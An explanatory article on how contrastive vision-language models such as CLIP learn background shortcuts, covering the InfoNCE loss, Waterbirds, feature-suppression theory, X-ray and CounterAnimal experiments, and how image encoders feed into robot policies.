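# Spurious correlations in vision-language models and hard-negative contrastive fine-tuning

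## What are contrastive vision-language models and spurious correlations?

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on captioned images from the internet. People use CLIP and its successors to classify and search images. Engineers also build the image-processing half of these models into larger systems, including chatbots that answer questions about pictures and programs that control robots.

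CLIP sometimes identifies an animal by its surroundings. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid one region of a photograph at a time and measured how far CLIP's score for its answer fell. In one wildlife photograph, CLIP misidentified the animal as a water snake because of the background. In another picture, a grassy field led CLIP to answer "croquet ball". Even when CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, it relied on the water around the bird.

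Researchers call this kind of link between a background and a name a spurious correlation. One proposed remedy is to train the model further on hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images so similar to the right one that the model can't use the background to distinguish them. The main questions are whether this works and whether a gain measured on photographs carries over to robots and navigation agents built on the same models.

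### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A learned matrix at the end of each encoder projects its encoder's list into a shared space, where the resulting image and caption vectors, called embeddings, have the same number of coordinates and are directly comparable.

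The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs. They first tried training the network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write very different text alongside similar images. Matching each image to its whole caption is an easier task and made training several times more efficient.

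Training runs in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The encoders embed all the images and captions, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every caption to form an $N \times N$ table. The $N$ entries on the diagonal are for the true pairs. The other $N^2 - N$ entries are for the negatives, mismatched pairs whose similarity the training should lower. Nobody has to write or label the negatives, because each image's wrong captions come from the other pairs in the batch. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions at each step.

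The loss, which training tries to make small, goes by the name InfoNCE. In the notation that Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, use (with $N$ for the batch size), it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{t}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{t}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j/\tau)}\right]$$

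Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $\mathbf{t}_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ run over all captions and images in the batch, including the matching ones. The $\top$ marks a dot product, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction on the left is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among the $N$ captions. The fraction on the right is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$ among the $N$ images. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both directions. It falls to zero only if every true pair gets a probability of one.

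The temperature $\tau$ determines how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a gull on a lake has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with a caption about a duck on a lake and 0.10 with a caption about a kitchen. At $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, the three captions get probabilities of about 55%, 42% and 3%. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value they allowed, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and almost 0%. The model learns $\tau$ during training.

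The loss pushes against each wrong caption in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so in this example the duck caption contributes a lot to training and the kitchen caption almost nothing. But CLIP draws its batches at random, and as Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out, whether a batch contains any close competitors is left to chance. Hard-negative methods deliberately add such competitors to the batch.

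SigLIP, a later model from Google, uses the same two-encoder design with a different loss. The loss treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two match. It passes their similarity through a sigmoid function, so the probability of a match doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to classify. It does this by matching images with texts, as it did in training. The user writes a short text for each class, usually with the template "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds these texts once. The image encoder then embeds each new image, and the model predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Dividing the similarities by the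 temperature and applying the softmax, the same exponential formula as in the loss, turns them into probabilities.

Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier's weights from descriptions of the classes. They also see each training batch as a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The wording of the prompt matters because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, includes both the bird and the construction machine called "crane". In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, and adding words such as "a type of pet" to the prompt helps make that clear. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings from 80 prompt templates.

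Nothing in this procedure marks which pixels belong to the animal. The image embedding represents the whole picture, including the lake, and the model picks the class whose text is most similar to that embedding.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property that makes a label correct, such as the shape of a bird's bill when the label is its species. A spurious feature accompanies the label in the training data without making it correct. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define these ideas formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They start from a task that maps input features to a target, and call some of those features relevant if the task is supposed to be solved with them. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious.

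Under this definition, the same feature can be core for one task and spurious for another. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious. The strength of the correlation doesn't affect whether a feature is spurious. A background that matches the label in every training image is still spurious, although no one could tell this from those images alone.

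Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a representative sample of photographs will contain this correlation. Other spurious correlations come from how people collected the data. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures in a dataset and signed them, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that dataset but not in others.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data. A model that learns a rule relying on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut, which fails when the correlation no longer holds. In principle, a model can train on correlated data without learning the shortcut. Because the shortcut gives correct answers as long as the correlation holds, a test set with the same correlation will not expose it, as in the water ouzel example.

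### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

A test that exposes a shortcut needs images in which the core feature and the spurious feature disagree. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, cut out each bird along its outline, and pasted it onto a new background of either water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds.

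The label has two values and the background has two values, which makes four combinations. Each combination of a label with a value of the spurious feature is a group. The training set of 4,795 images divides like this:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 95% of waterbirds | 5% of waterbirds (56 images) |
| Landbird | 5% of landbirds | 95% of landbirds |

In the validation and test sets, half of the images of each bird type show it on water and half on land, so the rare groups have enough images for a stable measurement. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

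Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, $\min_g \mathrm{acc}(g)$, where $g$ runs over the four groups and $\mathrm{acc}(g)$ is the share of images in group $g$ that the model labels correctly. A model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water is right on every image in the two common groups and wrong on every image in the two rare ones. Its average accuracy is 95% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures.

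Waterbirds has limits as a test. Its images are composites, and some show unlikely scenes, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. For this reason, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, use real wildlife photographs sorted by background, so that they can compare polar bears on snow with polar bears on grass. Waterbirds also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, an error that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects. The 5% share of counterexamples is also fairly generous. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also train on a harsher version in which the correlation is 100% and the two rare groups are empty.

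### From image encoder to robot

Developers often reuse the image encoder of a contrastive model in a generative vision-language model, which takes in an image and some text and writes text in reply. Such a model usually needs a component that turns the image into something a language model can process. Developers drop the contrastive model's text encoder and use the image encoder's vectors for individual patches of the image instead of a single embedding for the whole image. The language model processes these vectors alongside the words of the prompt. PaliGemma, a model from Google, joins the image encoder of SigLIP to the language model Gemma in this way.

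A vision-language-action model (VLA) is in turn built on a pretrained vision-language model, called its backbone. A VLA is a robot policy, a program that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its policy π0 on PaliGemma. According to *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the company disconnected the part that generates text and attached an "action expert", a smaller network that outputs continuous motor commands.

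Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, extended this design to a robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The robot first produces a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then a short sequence of movements to carry it out. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, report that the SigLIP encoder has 400 million parameters, Gemma 2.6 billion and the action expert 300 million. They stress that the action expert gets its information about the scene and the instruction only through the backbone. If the backbone confuses an object with its surroundings, the action expert has no other information about the scene with which to correct the error.

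Physical Intelligence has kept this design in its newer policies. According to the documentation of OpenTau, a reimplementation of the company's models, π0.6 replaced PaliGemma with the larger Gemma 3 and still uses a SigLIP encoder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) introduced the next version, which also uses Gemma 3.

Some VLAs have more complicated origins. OpenVLA, one of the policies that *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares, combines SigLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without captions. Other policies start from the Qwen family of vision-language models.

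### What stays frozen and what changes

At each step in this chain, engineers decide which parameters to freeze (leave at their current values) and which to train. In contrastive pre-training, for example, Radford and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders, while a later method, LiT, freezes an already trained image encoder and trains only the text encoder to match it.

Zero-shot prompting takes the least compute for classification because the whole model stays frozen. The method that takes the next least is to freeze the image encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings, often a single linear layer, called a linear probe. This classifier can give more or less weight to what the embedding contains, but changing how the encoder represents a bird or a lake requires unfreezing the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas retrain the encoder on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, then freeze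 it and fit linear classifiers on top. Hard-negative fine-tuning also has to change the encoders, or small modules added to them, to alter the embeddings.

Robot policies usually involve more retraining. π0.5 starts from a vision-language model trained on web data, then is trained in two more stages, first on a broad mixture of robot and web data and then on household tasks for a mobile robot. This kind of training changes the backbone's weights but not its architecture. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* was therefore able to copy π0's backbone weights into an ordinary PaliGemma, where they fitted exactly, and have the hybrid produce text. An image encoder that has lost a shortcut through fine-tuning would go through several more rounds of training before it guided a robot arm, each on data with its own correlations.

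## Why does contrastive training on images and captions teach shortcuts?

Photographs on the web usually show things in their typical settings, so the setting often predicts the words in the caption. CLIP's training batches are random, so most of the wrong captions in a batch describe completely different scenes, and the model can rule them out from the setting alone. Once it does this, learning what the object itself looks like reduces the loss only a little further.

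Researchers disagree about how far captions counteract shortcut learning. Two groups analysed nearly the same simplified version of CLIP and reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about how prominent the background is and how detailed the captions are.

### Objects and settings occur together

Agarwal and colleagues describe pairings of objects with backgrounds, such as zebras in grassland and sharks in water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in vision-language models. Captions often leave the background out, which adds to the problem. *SAGE* (2025) describes how a model may align the caption "a photo of a landbird" with the land instead of the bird when most pictures with that caption show a bird on land.

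Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much co-occurrence affects CLIP. They used LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and counted how often 21,718 different words appeared in its captions, alone and in pairs. For each pair of words they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

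$$\mathrm{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the two words appearing together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were independent. PMI is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance. Because PMI adjusts for how common each word is, it distinguishes words that rarely appear together from words that are rare on their own.

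Qu and Xie then generated images for 200,000 pairs. Each image showed an ImageNet object next to a second thing, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the object. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, so the model was worse at recognizing a broom, for example, next to something that brooms rarely appear with. A much larger CLIP model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

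Some of this could be because the image generator might draw unusual combinations less clearly. In a second test, Qu and Xie mostly avoided that problem by pasting a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs. CLIP did worse when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main one in captions, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points. They found a similar pattern in LLaVA, a generative vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder. But their method counts words, so it can't detect backgrounds that the captions don't mention and provides only indirect evidence about backgrounds.

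### Random negatives are easy to reject

A small example shows why the loss doesn't correct for these correlations. Suppose a batch has four image-caption pairs, and one image shows a gull on a lake. The other three captions describe a kettle in a kitchen, a dog in a park and a truck on a road, so each differs from the image in both object and background. Suppose also that the model uses only one feature, either the object or the background, and gives a similarity of 1 if that feature matches and 0 if it doesn't. The temperature is 0.2.

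If the model uses only the object, the right caption contributes $e^{1/0.2}=e^5$ to the softmax and each wrong caption contributes $e^0=1$. The loss for this image is

$$-\ln\frac{e^5}{e^5+3}=\ln(1+3e^{-5})\approx 0.020$$

If the model uses only the background, the similarities are the same, so the loss is also about 0.020. A model that can't tell the four captions apart has a loss of $\ln 4\approx 1.386$. Using either feature therefore cuts the loss by more than 98%, and minimizing the loss doesn't favor the gull over the lake.

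The feature that the model learns first also makes the other one harder to learn. At the start, the model gives the three wrong captions a combined probability of 75%. Once it can recognize the lake, that probability falls to about 2%. The loss pushes against the wrong captions in proportion to their probability, so the push is now almost 40 times weaker. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes the same problem in models that match sounds with text, where easy negatives supply little gradient, the signal used to update the model's weights.

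The background is less useful in real batches than in this example. Among CLIP's 32,767 wrong captions, some will usually mention a lake too, and the model can't reject those by recognising the lake alone. But many of them will be about boats or swimmers, which the model can reject without knowing what a gull looks like. A hard negative, such as a caption about a different bird on a lake, would make recognising the gull more useful than recognising the lake.

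### Which feature does the model learn first?

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Earlier work mostly measured it in small networks, but *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studies it in CLIP models. Simplicity bias usually helps a model generalize to new data, but it can also lead to shortcuts. For example, a model may recognize waterbirds by the blue water around them, which is probably simpler to detect than the shape of a bill.

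*Sparse CLIP* (2026) tracked individual features through training in a version of CLIP designed to be easier to interpret. Early in training, one feature responded to red fruits and unrelated creatures. It then narrowed to rose hips, and finally came to detect dog roses while still responding to hips. This is only one feature, but it fits the idea that a model starts with a coarse cue and keeps traces of it.

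### Feature suppression

When several features could each solve the training task, a model may represent only some of them, which is called feature suppression. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* traces the evidence for this in contrastive learning to Chen and colleagues (2021), who built datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of an easy feature could weaken or prevent the learning of a harder one.

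Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the InfoNCE loss itself allows shortcuts. They studied contrastive learning on images alone, where a matching pair is two altered copies of the same picture. In their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if changing that feature doesn't change the distribution of the embeddings. It distinguishes the feature if different values always produce separate sets of embeddings.

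They assumed that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, and let the number of random negatives grow to infinity. Under these conditions, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. This is because the loss then depends only on how close matching pairs are and how evenly the embeddings are spread over a sphere. An encoder that outputs a single evenly distributed feature does as well as possible on both. So training for longer or using more than three random negatives wouldn't necessarily break the tie between the gull and the lake.

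Robinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained models. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a dataset of simple images that each have one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the embeddings. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss did better on colour but worse on shape and texture. On a second dataset, of photographs with handwritten digits pasted on them, encoders with a lower loss did better at recognising the digit but worse at recognising the object in the photograph.

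They then made the task harder by lowering the temperature or choosing negatives more similar to the image. The encoders became better at shape and texture, but worse at colour. A second theorem explains this trade-off. If the matching pair and all the negatives have the same value for some feature, that feature can't help tell them apart, and every encoder that minimizes the limiting loss suppresses it. For example, if every caption in the batch were about a lake, the model would learn to ignore lakes. That would help it identify birds, but not find pictures of lakes.

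To avoid the trade, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It alters the embeddings during training to weaken whatever features the model currently relies on. For each image, it moves the matching embedding away from the image's own embedding and the negatives towards it, by the amount within a small radius $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. This turns out to be the same as subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the true pair and adding $\varepsilon$ to the similarity of every mismatched pair:

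$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\ln\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity of the true pair and $s_i^-$ is the similarity with negative $i$. The model trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the gull example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ raises the loss of the background-only model from 0.020 to 0.053, and the combined probability of the wrong captions from 2% to about 5%. Learning a second feature can therefore reduce the loss by more. But the object-only model has exactly the same loss, so the method doesn't favor the object over the background.

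Robinson and colleagues found that implicit feature modification improved colour, shape and texture together on Trifeature at all three temperatures they tried. The gains on real images were smaller, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1%.

### Synthetic shortcuts in images and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested whether suppression also happens when a model matches images with captions. They put a number in handwritten digits across the top of each image and added the same number to the end of its captions. The number is unrelated to the scene, but it identifies the right caption. This removed none of the original information, so a model that learned everything useful would do no worse.

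They fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They then tested how well each model found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a correct match is among the top one, five or ten results in each direction, so the maximum is 600. Both models had perfect scores when the test images and captions also had numbers. The table gives rounded scores on tests without numbers. Scores in the two columns with no remedy are averages over two sets of runs.

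| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436 | 464 | 495 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447 | 154 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3 | 275 | 3 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 364 | 1 | 71 | 1 |

VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP had already learned a lot about images before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with numbers on both the images and the captions lowered its scores. Putting numbers on only the images or only the captions did not hurt CLIP's scores, which rules out the explanation that the numbers covered part of the picture or disrupted the text encoder.

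Latent target decoding, one of the two remedies in the table, adds a second loss. It requires the caption's embedding to contain enough information to reconstruct a separate language model's representation of that caption. This helped both models when the training data had numbers. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP more but did not help VSE++, perhaps because VSE++ had no other features to use. Neither remedy restored the original scores.

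A unique number is a much stronger cue than a background, because many pictures show lakes but only one has a particular number. Bleeker and colleagues also tried weaker versions, in which several pairs in a batch could have the same number. Using fewer distinct numbers did less damage, and giving every pair the same number did not harm CLIP. The experiment shows that a contrastive loss can make a model discard what it has learned, but an ordinary background would probably cause smaller drops than those in the table.

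### A theorem about strong backgrounds

Wang and colleagues went a step further in 2024 and proved that, under certain conditions, CLIP's training favours the background over the object. Their model has one core feature and one spurious feature. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a background $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$. For a bird example, $+1$ could stand for "waterbird" and "water", and $-1$ for "landbird" and "land". The background agrees with the label with probability $p$. The two features follow normal distributions:

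$$z_{\mathrm{core}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2),\qquad z_{\mathrm{spu}}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}\,a,\sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2)$$

The number $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is the strength of the background relative to the object, which has strength 1. Both the image and its caption contain these two features. In training, $p$ is close to 1, but in the test it is 1/2, so the background is no longer informative.

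To make the problem solvable, Wang and colleagues use linear encoders, which just multiply their input by matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$, and a linearized version of the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\right]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^{\top}W_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ with caption $j$. The first part falls when true pairs become more similar than mismatched ones. The second part, with $\rho>0$, stops the weights from growing without limit.

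The theorem assumes that the background varies less than the object, that the training set is large, that the number of input dimensions is at least proportional to the training set's size, and that the background is strong, with $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}\geq(\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2+2)/2$. Then, with high probability, the trained model misclassifies at least about half of the test images whose background disagrees with the label. It still does well on images where they agree.

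The proof starts by finding the weights that minimize the loss. For linear encoders, the average gap between true and mismatched pairs depends only on how image features vary together with caption features in the training data. The best weights are therefore proportional to the matrix of these covariances. The prompt for a class mentions the object but no particular background, so the image's score for the class $+1$ is proportional to

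$$(1+\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2)\,z_{\mathrm{core}}+\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}(2p-1)\,z_{\mathrm{spu}}$$

The model predicts $+1$ if this score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. For a waterbird on land, $z_{\mathrm{core}}$ averages 1 and $z_{\mathrm{spu}}$ averages $-\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}$. When $p$ is close to 1, the average score is about $1+\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2-\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}^2$. If the background is strong enough to make this average negative, the model classifies most such birds as landbirds.

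This derivation uses $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}(2p-1)$, which follows from the stated data model, where the published proof has $2\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}p-1$. The two expressions are equal only when $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}=1$. Under this derivation, the background outweighs the core feature once $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2}$. When $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}=1$, that threshold is about 1.41, compared with 1.5 in the published condition. The published condition is always stricter, so the conclusion still holds.

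The image background gets its weight in the score from its link to the object in the caption. This weight is the same whether or not the captions mention the background, which fits *SAGE*'s description of how "landbird" becomes linked to land.

The linearized loss has no temperature and gives every negative the same weight, so this theorem doesn't cover what happens when some negatives are harder than others. Theories of the full loss also involve covariance. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that training on the CLIP loss is equivalent to splitting a cross-covariance matrix into its main directions by singular value decomposition.

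### How detailed captions can help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had already used the same linearized loss in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* to argue that CLIP is more robust than ordinary supervised learning, which trains a classifier on labeled images. Their first data model is the one above with $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}=1$, so the background is exactly as strong as the object. The average score for a waterbird on land is then about $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2$, which is positive, and the model is right more often than not.

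With $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}=1$, it gets 69% of these images right, and at least 81% of all test images. No model could exceed 85%. A supervised classifier is right on at most a third of the images with a misleading background, according to a theorem Sagawa and colleagues proved in 2020.

The difference arises because contrastive training also compares images of the same class with each other. A supervised classifier only has to separate cows from other animals, and if nearly all the cows are on grass, the grass is a more consistent cue than the cows, which vary in shape and colour. A contrastive model also has to match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's. Details that vary from cow to cow help with this, so the model gives the cow more weight.

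This only works if the captions describe those details. If they just say "cow", the term $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2$ disappears from the weight, and accuracy on images with a misleading background falls to about 50%. Describing how the background varies makes almost no difference.

Xue and colleagues found a second way for captions to help, which works even when the background is much stronger than the object. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, so a classifier might treat green as part of what makes something a tree. But bare trees appear behind wolves and ski resorts. If the captions mention the trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees aren't always green. A supervised classifier has only the label "wolf" for a wolf picture, so it learns nothing about trees from it.

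In the data model for this case, classes come in $m$ pairs, and each class has a core feature and a spurious feature that always go together in its own training images but vary independently in images of other classes. The spurious feature is $\alpha$ times as strong as the core one, and $\beta$ is the strength of features in the images of other classes. With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, supervised learning gets at most 60% of test images right. The contrastive model gets all of them right if $m$ is above roughly 1,800 and the captions mention everything. With twice as many classes, the captions can leave out about half of the incidental details. If they leave out more, accuracy drops to 50% or less.

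Xue and colleagues tested these predictions with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In training, 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 were on shades of blue, and 99.5% of the digits from 5 to 9 were on shades of red. The test backgrounds were random. Contrastive training beat supervised learning when the simulated captions specified the exact digit, but lost much of its accuracy when they only specified whether it was in the 0 to 4 or 5 to 9 group. It hardly mattered whether the captions specified the shade of the background.

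They also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders with two sets of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. On altered versions of ImageNet, the contrastive models did better than would be expected of supervised models with the same ordinary accuracy. Replacing the captions with plain labels reduced this advantage. But the contrastive models had lower ordinary accuracy, so they scored about the same as the supervised models on the altered images.

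### Which assumptions divide the two theories?

The theories of Wang and colleagues and of Xue and colleagues differ mainly in how strong they take the background to be. In the two-feature model, CLIP does better than chance on misleading backgrounds if $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}=1$ and worse than chance if $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is well above 1. Wang and colleagues justify a high value by noting that the background can fill a large part of an image. This is reasonable, but a background's area isn't the same as how strongly a network responds to it.

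The two papers also make different assumptions about what else the training data contains. Wang and colleagues have only two classes, so their model can't learn about an object from pictures of other things. The huge variety of objects and scenes in web data favours Xue and colleagues, but many web captions are short and leave out most of what is in the picture, which favours Wang and colleagues.

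Wang and colleagues tested their theorem by fine-tuning CLIP on ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour 80% of the time. The contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over supervised fine-tuning when the colours changed. However, the captions named only the object, or the object and the background colour. They never described how one object differed from another of the same kind, so Xue and colleagues' first mechanism would also predict little benefit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about short captions than about contrastive learning in general.

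CLIP uses the background even in the theory of Xue and colleagues. In their first example, it classifies 69% of images correctly when the background is misleading, but about 93% when the background agrees with the label. A model can therefore be more robust than a supervised classifier and still rely heavily on a shortcut.

### Evidence from watermarked X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, found this combination in medical images. They suspected that a model trained with text might ignore visual features that the text doesn't mention. To test this, they added watermarks to chest X-rays, with a different symbol for each of five findings. In training, 81% of the images had the correct symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. They trained one model on the X-rays and radiologists' reports with a CLIP-style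 loss, and another on the X-rays and diagnostic labels.

In the hardest test, each finding's watermark appeared only on images without that finding. Palepu and Beam measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The supervised model scored 0.001, so it relied almost entirely on the watermark. The CLIP-style model scored 0.165, which is better but still far worse than guessing. The reports didn't mention the watermarks, but they described the findings that went with them, which was enough for the CLIP-style model to learn the shortcut.

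The models differed more after further training on a small set of X-rays without watermarks. The supervised model reached only 0.012, while the CLIP-style model reached 0.648. Its image encoder had apparently kept more information about the lungs, which a new classifier could use. Training with text didn't prevent the shortcut, but it made the shortcut easier to remove.

Later studies of CLIP also suggest that it learns core features without always relying on them. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) concludes that CLIP learns both stable and spurious features in pre-training, but often relies on context when it classifies images without further training. When CLIP had to distinguish spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on beaches. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse at handling ambiguous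 words such as "crane" and writing in the picture. CLIP therefore seems to depend less completely on shortcuts than VSE++ did in the experiment with numbers. If the embedding already encodes the spider's shape, fine-tuning may only need to give that shape more weight.

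## How much do CLIP-style models rely on spurious cues, and how is this measured?

Most CLIP models are 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate on animals photographed in unusual surroundings than on the same species in their usual ones. The background's contribution to this difference is harder to determine, because an animal in an unusual place may also be in a different pose, further away or partly hidden. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by hiding parts of the image, replacing the background or cutting the animal out, and their results appear to conflict at first.

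### The CounterAnimal dataset

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs, to accompany their theorem about strong backgrounds. They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, that showed several kinds of animal, or in which the animal was small or mostly hidden. They labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

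In the last step, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, to help choose the test images. (The letter in such names gives the model's size, from B through L, H and G to bigG, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into.) The model classified each photograph into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. They put photographs with the background where the model did best into an easy set, and those with the background where it did worst into a hard set. The two sets cover 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

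This model correctly classified 97.62% of the photographs of polar bears (ImageNet's "ice bear" class) on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. Its average accuracy over all classes fell from 67% on the easy set to 37% on the hard set. CLIP models that were not used to choose the photographs also did worse on the hard set. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 69% to 46%, and the larger ViT-L/14 fell from 85% to 70%. Results for individual classes varied more. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 recognized 94% of the polar bears on grass, and it did slightly better on hyenas on roads than on hyenas in grass, even though grass was supposed to be the easy background for hyenas.

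If CLIP learned these links from its training data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. Wang and colleagues checked this by searching LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, for each animal and counting the backgrounds in the top 100 results. For polar bears, they found 17 on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list.

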